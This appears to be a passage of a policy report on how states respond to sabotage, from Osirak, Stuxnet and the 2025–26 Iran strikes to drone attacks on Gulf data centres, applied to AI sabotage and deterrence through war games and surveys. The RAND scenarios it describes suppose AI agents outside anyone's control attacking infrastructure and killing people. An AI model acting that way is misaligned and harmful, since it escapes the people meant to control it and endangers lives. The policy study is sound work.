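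In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer concluded from several new Iraqi sources that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. Reiter thinks Saddam had already told his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb, so the two disagree about how far the raid was responsible for the weapons programme. Both think it probably made Saddam more determined to get a bomb.

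Syria's nuclear programme seems to have ended on 6 September 2007, when Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Syria denied that it had been a reactor and cleared the site. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted secrecy so that Bashar al-Assad would not feel forced to retaliate. Assad also could not protest without admitting that he had hidden a reactor from international inspectors.

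The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why the two countries might have reacted differently. A state with little nuclear industry may find it too expensive to start again, and may struggle to find another foreign supplier. A state that has mastered more of the technology can rebuild sooner, and its scientists and officials have a stake in doing so. She calls this a plausible hypothesis, but there are too few cases to test it properly. Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, would also have made it difficult to build a second reactor.

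### Iran, from malware to war

The Stuxnet malware changed the speed of uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. David Sanger, the New York Times reporter who named the United States and Israel as the attackers in 2012, wrote that Iranian engineers had at first blamed faulty parts or themselves. Obama administration officials told him that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in a 2013 *RUSI Journal* article, found little evidence of such a delay, since Iran kept increasing its enrichment capacity.

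Iran began hacking foreign companies after Stuxnet, but did not respond with force. From late 2011, hackers working for Iranian companies flooded the websites of American banks with traffic until customers could not use them. In August 2012, malware known as Shamoon wiped some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. A 2013 National Security Agency document leaked by Edward Snowden described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector. By then, Iran had grievances besides Stuxnet, because the United States was also trying to cut Iranian banks and oil off from world markets.

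Iran had still accepted the loss under the definition used here, because slowing down bank websites was unlikely to start a war. The United States also accepted its much smaller loss, and brought criminal charges against seven Iranians in 2016. But most of Iran's reaction came more than a year after Stuxnet was discovered.

Later sabotage had a more direct effect on the nuclear programme. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's past weapons work, and within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent. In April 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons. Iran was also enriching more to press for relief from American sanctions, but each attack helped the officials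 who wanted to go further. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known operating enrichment plants. This time Iran retaliated immediately. It fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed around 30 people. It was far more careful with the United States, firing 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving enough warning that nobody died. A ceasefire followed the next day. Israel had also killed Iranian generals and scientists, so Iran was responding to much more than the loss of its centrifuges.

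The strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The Straits Times noted in October 2026 that not even Israel alleged that Iran was enriching uranium. But the strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Before the war, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors could visit every nuclear site Iran had declared. Iran has since barred them from the bombed sites, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, believes that a little over 200 kilograms of the most enriched uranium is still in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran says it has another enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that Washington has offered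 $20 million for information about the programme.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to prevent it from building a bomb. Iran responded by striking targets in Gulf states and closing the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April, and the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but fighting resumed within about two weeks. On 1 December, American forces were still escorting ships through the strait and US-Iran talks had been stuck for months, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' loss of the Senate, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that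 is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026).

Iran could not do comparable damage to American nuclear facilities, so it attacked shipping and American partners instead, a response known as horizontal escalation. A much weaker victim can do serious harm this way. Iran's attackers could learn little from its earlier restraint about how it would behave once the attacks became large and open. Sabotage did not settle the nuclear dispute, though the dispute might well have led to war without it.

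### Drones against data centres

Iran's targets in the Gulf included data centres. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded close enough to a third site, in Bahrain, to damage it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a giant company that rents out computing power.

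Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the attacks on Amazon's cloud sites and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*. Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later that month. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but they did not disclose whether the attacks affected their work.

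Early reports made the damage from Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres sound manageable. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, and repairs in the Emirates seemed to be progressing. Six months later, more than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five at each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, as Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported. Some customers lost their data permanently. A government that had to choose its response in the first week would have badly underestimated the damage.

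The company moved customers to other regions, and the Emirates let some organisations store data abroad despite its usual rules. Emirati officials have discussed underground data centres and drone defences. By September, OpenAI had not signed a lease at a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi, but Microsoft was going ahead with a smaller project there.

The United States was already bombing Iran, so its behaviour cannot show how it would have answered the same strikes in peacetime. The strikes are more useful as evidence about the damage. A few drones disabled large, well-run facilities for more than half a year, and the water that put out the fires added to the damage. AI data centres are generally bigger and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly because of their chips.

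### When the victim had nuclear weapons

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at five air bases with 117 small drones launched from trucks hidden inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that analysts at Jane's confirmed at least 22 were heavily damaged or destroyed. The aircraft hit included Tu-95s, nuclear-capable bombers that Russia no longer builds.

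Russia had long said that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* calls it remarkable that Ukraine attacked those forces anyway. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear ultimatum, according to GMF's *Caught in the Spider's Web*, but the government went ahead with peace talks in Istanbul the day after the attack. Later that week it fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine. According to EurAsian Times, this looked so routine that Russian bloggers did not immediately recognise it as retaliation.

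Operation Spiderweb did not threaten Russia's ability to destroy an enemy with missiles launched from silos and submarines. Using a nuclear weapon against Ukraine might also have lost Moscow the support of China and India. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the nuclear arms expert Pavel Podvig says Ukraine also seems to have taken care to limit the attack.

Russia's conduct is good evidence that a nuclear power can lose valuable strategic weapons without using nuclear ones, but weaker evidence about how China and the United States would treat each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded only that such attacks do not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional war, and noted that Russian nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. If American agents had carried out the attack, Russia would have had to consider whether the United States was about to attack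 the rest of its arsenal.

The existing war also made Russia's response easier to choose. Russia was already bombing Ukraine almost every night, so it could retaliate by sending more missiles than usual, without resorting to a new kind of attack. China would not have that option if one of its data centres were burned down in peacetime. Even a small attack on an American target would be a new kind of act, and both governments would have to guess what it meant.

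### Two attacks that never happened

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending paramilitary teams to destroy them, and American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China could be more dangerous than anything the United States had faced since the Second World War. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow raised the idea of acting against China with Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest.

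A State Department study helped weaken the case for an attack. As The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts, the study argued that American forces would remain so much stronger than China's that a Chinese bomb need not restrict what the United States did in Asia. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not end that imbalance. The study predicted that China would continue its border probes and support for revolutions much as before. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study well.

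In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, although they might reconsider if war broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium. They had misjudged the enrichment plant's progress, so an attack based on their assessment might have hit the wrong facility first. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test.

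By 1969 China had atomic and hydrogen bombs, though few ways to deliver them. That March, Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. In August, a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. Nixon told his advisers that he did not want to see China crushed. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack. According to Shevchenko, another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that a smaller nuclear attack would not defeat so large a country and could lead to an endless war.

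Moscow may have been bluffing, but its threats had an effect. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), argues that Chinese leaders ignored them until the head of the CIA told journalists about the Soviet soundings, and only then took them seriously. China then agreed to border talks. Its leaders were still so afraid of a surprise attack that in October they left Beijing and put their forces, including their few nuclear missiles, on alert.

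This is probably the closest historical parallel to MAIM, since one nuclear power hinted at destroying another's most important strategic programme. The hints led China to negotiate over the border but did not stop its nuclear programme, and China carried out two more nuclear tests that September. The hints also made an accidental war more likely. A government that threatened a rival's AI projects might likewise get talks about something else while the projects continued.

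### How attackers' choices distort the record

Attackers choose their targets, so the cases above are not a fair sample. Israel bombed Osirak while Iraq was at war with Iran. It attacked Iran in 2025 after crippling Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and destroying much of Iran's air defence. Washington and Moscow both held back from attacking China. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls attacks on nuclear facilities relatively rare. A statistical study that he and Sarah Kreps published in 2010 covers only programmes in states without nuclear weapons, so it does not show how nuclear-armed states respond.

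The record of past responses can mislead if saboteurs mostly chose weak victims. Suppose they could attack 50 weak states, each with a 90 per cent chance of absorbing an attack, and 50 strong states, each with a 30 per cent chance. If they attack 40 of the weak states and 10 of the strong ones, 36 weak states and 3 strong ones will absorb the damage, which is 78 per cent of those attacked. A historian might conclude that states usually absorb sabotage, but a leader considering an attack on a strong state should expect only a 30 per cent chance that it will do so.

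In 1964, American officials held back from attacking China's nuclear programme partly because of the risk of retaliation and partly because they had come to think that a Chinese bomb would change less than they had feared. Their restraint is therefore better evidence of what they expected to gain than of how China would have responded. A government that expected a rival's AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage might attack despite a high risk of retaliation, as Ukraine did when it was already fighting for survival. The historical cases would then be a poor guide, because the saboteur would no longer be choosing only safe targets.

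States may absorb minor sabotage even more often than the known cases suggest, because secrecy distorts the record. Historians cannot count sabotage that both sides have hidden or that the victim mistook for an accident. If Stuxnet had not spread beyond Natanz, the public might still blame Iran's centrifuge failures on faulty equipment. Hidden attacks probably led to large retaliation less often than famous ones, since large retaliation is hard to hide.

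A state that sabotaged an AI project would probably also choose a method it expected its rival to tolerate, such as corrupting a training run, and attack when tensions were low. To that extent, the record of restraint applies to AI. But the saboteur has to predict the response correctly, and it may know no more about the rival's cabinet than the United States knew about China's enrichment plant in 1964.

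### What carries over to AI

A state whose AI programme is sabotaged will most likely respond, in the long term, by making the programme larger and more secret. Iraq hid its nuclear work after 1981, and Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since 2025. The American and Chinese governments could move their best AI projects into guarded or underground sites and tell outsiders less. Braut-Hegghammer warns that attacks on nuclear programmes can lead states to continue the work in secret while giving outsiders a false sense of security. The problem would be worse with AI, because rivals already find progress hard to observe.

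A larger effort could also make up for the delay. Suppose a project needs 24 more months and sabotage adds 6 months of work. If the government then speeds the project up by 25 per cent, the 30 months of work take 24 and it finishes on the original date. Iraq's programme had a few hundred people, so it had plenty of room to expand. A leading AI company already spends billions and works about as fast as it can, so more money might not help much at first. But a government could give it other companies' chips and engineers. Few would accept that in normal times, though an attack might give the government an excuse.

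The United States and China both have mature AI industries whose engineers could repeat their work. If Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis is right, an attack on either country's programme is therefore more likely to strengthen it than to end it. Programmes that depend on foreign suppliers are a partial exception, because they can be harder to rebuild. Syria relied on North Korea for its reactor, and France never rebuilt Iraq's Osirak reactor. Chinese laboratories that use foreign chips might have trouble replacing a ruined data centre, and American companies would have a similar problem if they could no longer buy chips from Taiwan.

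A state whose AI programme was sabotaged would not have Syria's reason for silence. Assad could not complain about losing a reactor he was not supposed to have, but training a large AI model is legal and companies boast about it. An American or Chinese victim could present itself as innocent, which would make it easier to win support for retaliation. It would also have far better means of retaliating than Iraq or Syria had. China, for example, could use its hackers' existing access to American infrastructure.

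Nuclear weapons would make both sides more cautious about missiles and bombs, as Russia's restraint suggests, but would do less to discourage cyberattacks, theft or harassment of companies. The historical cases therefore make it fairly safe to predict that a nuclear power would not start a war over one corrupted training run. They are a much weaker guide to how it would respond to a fourth or fifth attack, or to strikes that killed people. In Iran's case, 15 years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and open war, and governments that expect AI to change the balance of power within a few years may not wait that long.

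## What war games and survey experiments show about retaliation

Great powers have rarely sabotaged each other's most important programmes, so researchers rely on hypothetical cases. In a survey experiment, they describe an imaginary attack to many people, change one detail at a time and compare the answers. In a war game, a smaller group, often with former officials among them, works through a crisis while the organisers take notes. Most of this research concerns ordinary cyberattacks, but since 2025 RAND has also run games about advanced AI.

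### The same damage by different means

Lawyers who judge an attack by its scale and effects would treat a cyberattack and a bomb alike if they did the same damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, tested whether the American public would do the same by comparing responses to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks with equal effects. Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after the cyberattack, so they seemed to regard it as a different kind of act.

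Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, proposed another explanation. Cyberattacks are usually more covert than bombings, and people may hesitate to retaliate because they are unsure who was responsible or because the news comes late. Their survey experiment varied the type of attack, its effects, how certain the attribution was and how long it took. Covertness reduced support for retaliation, but they found no evidence that the severity of the effects determined it. A survey can test only the range of effects it describes, so this result doesn't show that people would react to a spoiled training run as they would to a massacre.

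The two explanations predict different public reactions to a suspicious fire at a data centre. If the method matters most, the public should react to arson much as it would to a missile, since both are physical attacks. If covertness matters most, it should react more as it would to a corrupted model. Both explanations predict that the corrupted model should provoke the least anger.

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Joshua Kertzer, 2022) compared experiments that researchers had run on both elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. Surveys of the public are therefore some evidence of how leaders would react, although a president also has classified evidence and advisers with their own aims. The respondents also judged a single attack on one day, so their answers cannot show how patient they would be after a third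 attack or a month of television coverage.

### Confidence in a secret weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game run more like an experiment. Its 580 players formed teams that led an imaginary nuclear-armed state through a crisis with another. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command systems had a cyber vulnerability, and some learned that they could hack into the rival's.

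In the war games, teams at risk of losing control of their nuclear weapons showed little sign of rushing to use them. Some were inclined to give launch authority to lower commanders or automated systems, which would make an accident more likely. The researchers were more worried by teams with access to the rival's systems, because confidence in that access encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

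For AI sabotage, this suggests watching the side that thinks it has the better secret weapon. A sabotaged state with hidden access to the saboteur's data centres may expect to retaliate quickly and cleanly, overlooking the risk that the access fails or that the saboteur discovers it and concludes a larger attack is coming. But the game concerned nuclear command, which every player would recognise as extremely dangerous to attack. Teams might be bolder still with a commercial laboratory, or might see less reason to attack it at all.

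### Do cyber operations escalate?

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan (2023) argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that cyber operations rarely lead to escalation, largely because of their limits. An attack requires access to a particular system, which may take months to get, so a victim often has nothing ready to hit back with. The effects tend to be temporary and hard to predict. Secrecy also lets both governments avoid a public confrontation.

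Cyber operations can sometimes help calm a crisis. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off air strikes and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The cyberattack let him respond without killing anyone, and Iran could tolerate it more easily than bombing.

The historical record mostly supports the finding that cyberattacks rarely provoke military retaliation. A possible exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. The pattern may not hold between great powers in an acute crisis. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Jason Healey and Robert Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calm periods but increase it when war seems close, because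 surprise then becomes more valuable. A government might ignore an intrusion in a quiet year but treat the same intrusion during a crisis as the start of a war.

Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states break into foreign networks to learn about threats, but the same access can be used for an attack, and the victim cannot easily tell which is intended. A Chinese intelligence service that entered an American laboratory's network only to measure its progress might therefore seem to be preparing to wreck a training run.

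AI could also remove some of the limits the Lonergans' argument depends on. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks the shortage of experts has been the most important constraint, and expects AI to relieve it. If he is right, attacks could become larger and more frequent. Victims could also prepare retaliation faster, which would leave less time for people to calm down before responding.

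The Lonergans therefore have the stronger case when the attack is a single corrupted training run in a quiet period, but their argument is much less reassuring about a long series of attacks, or about one attack that a government thinks will decide which country leads in AI.

### When players asked whether they were at war

No cyberattack has yet killed large numbers of people, so there is little historical evidence of how officials would respond to one. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three war games run to find out at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet-level officials. Each group faced a different attack on the United States, and at the end the organisers asked the players whether the country was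 at war.

| | Russia game | China game | Iran game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Power grid, in winter | Water plant in Chicago | Hoover Dam |
| Deaths | A few, indirectly | Some, with thousands poisoned | Thousands |
| Confidence about the attacker | Very low | Low | High |
| Crisis abroad | New offensive in Ukraine | Quarantine of Taiwan | Renewed regional fighting |
| Times players said "kinetic" | 2 | 6 | 20 |

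In the Iran game, players called for military strikes almost at once. In the Russia game, some wanted to blame Moscow publicly before the evidence was complete, while others thought they could do little until they knew more. They worried that waiting would invite another attack, but also that allies would not support force against a country that might be innocent.

The players in the China game disagreed about whether the poisoning was an act of war. The player acting as director of the National Security Agency thought the attackers might have meant only to make people ill. The chief of staff replied that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows that people will die, and that events around Taiwan made it more clearly an act of war. Players mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago only 11, and the Taiwan crisis seemed to reduce their doubts about who was responsible.

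When the organisers asked about intent, most players in all three games said it didn't matter. A saboteur who explained that they only wanted to slow a dangerous AI race might therefore get little sympathy, particularly if someone had died.

Players in every game wanted at least a cyber response, but few expected one to be enough. One player said that a secret response would not satisfy Americans, who would need to see something physical. This is a problem for retaliation in kind, because quietly corrupting a Chinese training run would be one of the safest responses but also one of the least visible. The problem largely disappears if the public never learns of the original attack. In the Russia game, the cyber experts told their colleagues that they had no suitable weapon ready and might need weeks to prepare one, much as the Lonergans would expect.

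Players in the China game discussed economic retaliation more than players in the other games did, but only a quarter included it in their written responses. They recognised that serious sanctions on China would also hurt the United States. Some proposed attacking Chinese infrastructure, while others feared that Beijing would see an attack on its homeland as disproportionate, even though China had apparently just attacked the US homeland.

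The Iran game combined deaths with the best evidence and the weakest enemy, and any of the three could explain the players' aggression, so the table doesn't prove that deaths lead to war. Harding and colleagues recognise this and want to run more games that separate the three factors. With only a high and a low setting for each factor, they would have eight combinations to test. Ten games of each combination, with a dozen players per game, would require 960 people.

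### RAND's games about advanced AI

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players act as the president's senior national security advisers and respond to an AI crisis over two turns. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players do not know at first who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

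The best response to a Chinese attack was incompatible with the best response to a rogue AI. If China had attacked, players considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. Mobilising against China would have made that help very hard to get, so wrongly blaming China could have ruined the right response as well as provoking an innocent country. Until they knew who was responsible, players looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

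Doubt about who had attacked encouraged players to delay. But they said they would lean towards aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures if they could not rule out more attacks in the coming days. A sabotaged state would probably face both kinds of doubt at once. Its investigators might need a month to identify the saboteur, while its engineers warned that other training runs could be corrupted the next day.

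Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, gave players a stronger reason to hurry. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the scenario. American intelligence discovers a Chinese AI system that finds and repairs software flaws at unprecedented speed, and the United States starts losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks as the system repairs them. Cyberattacks then hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points towards Beijing, but an AI beyond its operators' control or some third party could be responsible.

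In the six sessions, the United States was the victim of the cyberattacks. Many players favoured aggressive action anyway, including sabotaging the Chinese AI system and using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". Others raised the idea of intelligence operations to acquire the model.

The earlier values illustrate their reasoning. Retaliating against the right country is worth 8, doing nothing 6 and hitting the wrong country 2. Leaving out the risk of war, a government that is 81 per cent sure of the culprit can expect about 6.9 from acting now. If it could learn for certain who was responsible by waiting a month, waiting would be better only if it had more than a 53 per cent chance of keeping its access that long. In Cyber Surprise, the United States was already losing its access.

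Players who feared a lasting shift in power also had a reason to sabotage the Chinese system even if someone else had launched the cyberattacks, because sabotage would weaken a dangerous rival. Doubt about who attacked therefore restrains punishment more than it restrains a preventive attack. A government could present a preventive attack as punishment, and might not notice that it was doing so.

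Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, examined beliefs about being first to AGI in a scenario with no attack to complicate players' responses. In the scenario, Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players in six runs disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response and were willing to cut through the government's usual procedures to get it. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

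Players who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind China preferred an understanding with Beijing, even if the United States lost some of its lead. All the players faced the same scenario, so their different recommendations seem to have come largely from what they already believed about AI. But RAND did not assign those beliefs at random, and players who expected a first-mover advantage may also have been more hawkish to begin with.

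Of these games, Societal Warfare comes closest to a physical attack on AI. In it, China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack quickly enough to respond, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on them (2026). They also thought ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might be too weak. A saboteur that used local extremists or hired criminals could therefore gain time, though its victim might be angrier once the evidence became clear.

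Senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France ran into a similar difficulty in exercises described by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The players had no agreed point at which this became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they faced when they could have been responding. No great power had attacked them, so the exercises did not test retaliation against one, but they do suggest that slow recognition is a problem in Europe as well as in the United States.

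RAND has also built a game about preventive attack, called Breakwater, in which the United States and China compete to develop advanced AI and may try to slow each other with cyberattacks, military force or other means. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) sets out the questions behind the game: when a competitor would take such action, how its beliefs about AI timelines would affect the risks it would take, and what would stabilise the contest. RAND describes its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Breakwater addresses the saboteur's decision more directly than Robot Insurgency does, but a few early plays can't establish how often either government would attack.

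### Why the games cannot predict a decision

Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency exercises, 7 were current or former senior officials whom RAND classed as principals, 10 were government staff and 33 were analysts. One exercise had no principals and nine junior analysts. RAND wanted a wide range of opinions, which is useful for finding gaps in government plans. It is less helpful for predicting a president's choice, because a real cabinet would have fewer researchers and more people with elections or departments to consider.

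In the CSIS games and the *Infinite Potential* exercises, the organisers wrote China's actions in advance instead of having anyone play its leaders. The exercises can therefore show how Americans argue about retaliation but not how Beijing would respond to it. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn revealed that the AI agents were responsible, whatever the players had recommended in the first, so a group that favoured force never learned whether China would back down or retaliate. None of the exercises had Chinese officials decide how to respond to American sabotage, which would be needed to test whether the two governments would behave alike.

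Players in a war game cannot lose a real city or election, which might make them bolder than real leaders. They also feel none of the anger that real deaths would cause, which could make them more cautious. The *Infinite Potential* exercises last two hours and require no preparation, whereas a real crisis might continue for weeks, with tired officials receiving contradictory reports. Players also only recommend actions to an imaginary president, and people may advise a strike more readily than they would order one.

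A game's design can push players towards an answer. Two Moonshots gave China a 12-month deadline, and Cyber Surprise showed American access vanishing, so both made urgency seem reasonable. *Wargame Pathologies*, a study discussed by the Atlantic Council, examines how weaknesses in a game's scenario, rules, participants and other elements can make it fail. The rules matter as much as the scenario. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a game about cyberattacks on American transport, a side won a move if it had three more tokens on a target than its opponent, and a different margin could have produced a different winner.

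The small number of games adds to the uncertainty. If 60 per cent of all similar groups would recommend sabotage, six randomly chosen groups would still all recommend it about one time in 20. Six unanimous games would therefore be weak evidence that nearly every cabinet would agree. RAND's *Infinite Potential* synthesizes 26 games, including Cyber Surprise, but they used five different scenarios and so are not repetitions of one test.

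Contributors to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, want more games designed like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistical analysis. They would also include calibrated AI players. Such games could separate the effect of deaths from the effect of attribution. Chinese participants would make the games much more informative, though no one could use them to predict what a particular leader will do.

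American officials have acted against the lessons of their own war games before. In September 1964, senior officials including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, took part in Sigma II, a Pentagon game in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up. Six months later, the United States began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign against North Vietnam. The game was a fairly good guide to North Vietnam's behaviour, but anyone who used it to forecast American policy would have expected the United States not to bomb.

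## Would Washington or Beijing back down?

Before sabotaging an AI project, a government would want to know how its rival was likely to respond, and war games can only give it hints. Delaney offers an estimate. He breaks the forecast of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) into three claims, with the United States ahead in AI and China as the saboteur, and gives each a rough probability:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
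2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI (60 per cent).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that this process will slow AI development by at least six months. For a case to count, China must expect either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of its status as a great power, and the sabotage must delay American AI by at least six months. A corrupted training run that set it back by only three weeks would not count.

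The result is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. It would be 15 per cent if each were 10 points lower and 39 per cent if each were 10 points higher.

The figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. This is not the same as a 17 per cent chance of war, because Washington could rebuild its data centres in safer places and carry on without retaliating. Delaney uses "backing down" to mean giving up the race for superintelligence, which is a much larger concession than accepting the loss without retaliating. If he is right that the United States would back down 60 per cent of the time, the chance that it would accept the loss must be higher, because some US governments would accept it and keep racing.

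### What China would have to believe

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, and poor security at American laboratories would help it do so. But even with good spies, Beijing might not know what an unprecedented technology would do. He notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could be looking for a different route to superintelligence when the Americans succeed.

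Even a Chinese government that expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage might not expect to be crushed. Delaney points out that a country able to win any confrontation could still suffer heavy losses. A fight with China could take resources away from a booming American economy, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could still destroy American cities. He suggests that Washington could also write into the rules governing its models that they must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build an AI without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits. Patell and Guest suggest that a weaker promise might still be enough for a rival that was unsure of the danger.

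China might also not want to attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work and then put it to better use. Under that plan, sabotaging an American model would destroy something Beijing hoped to steal. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

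TIME's article on MAIM predicts much more confidently that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would stand by if an American monopoly on power were imminent. The disagreement is partly about timing, because a Chinese government content to follow in 2026 might feel differently once American AI systems were visibly designing their own successors.

### Why Washington might give way

Delaney expects the United States to back down mainly because its public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. This seems right, but Americans are not always averse to using nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported a survey in which about 60 per cent of Americans would have approved of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians, if the alternative was losing 20,000 American soldiers in an invasion.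 China, unlike Iran, could strike back with nuclear weapons, so voters would probably be much more cautious.

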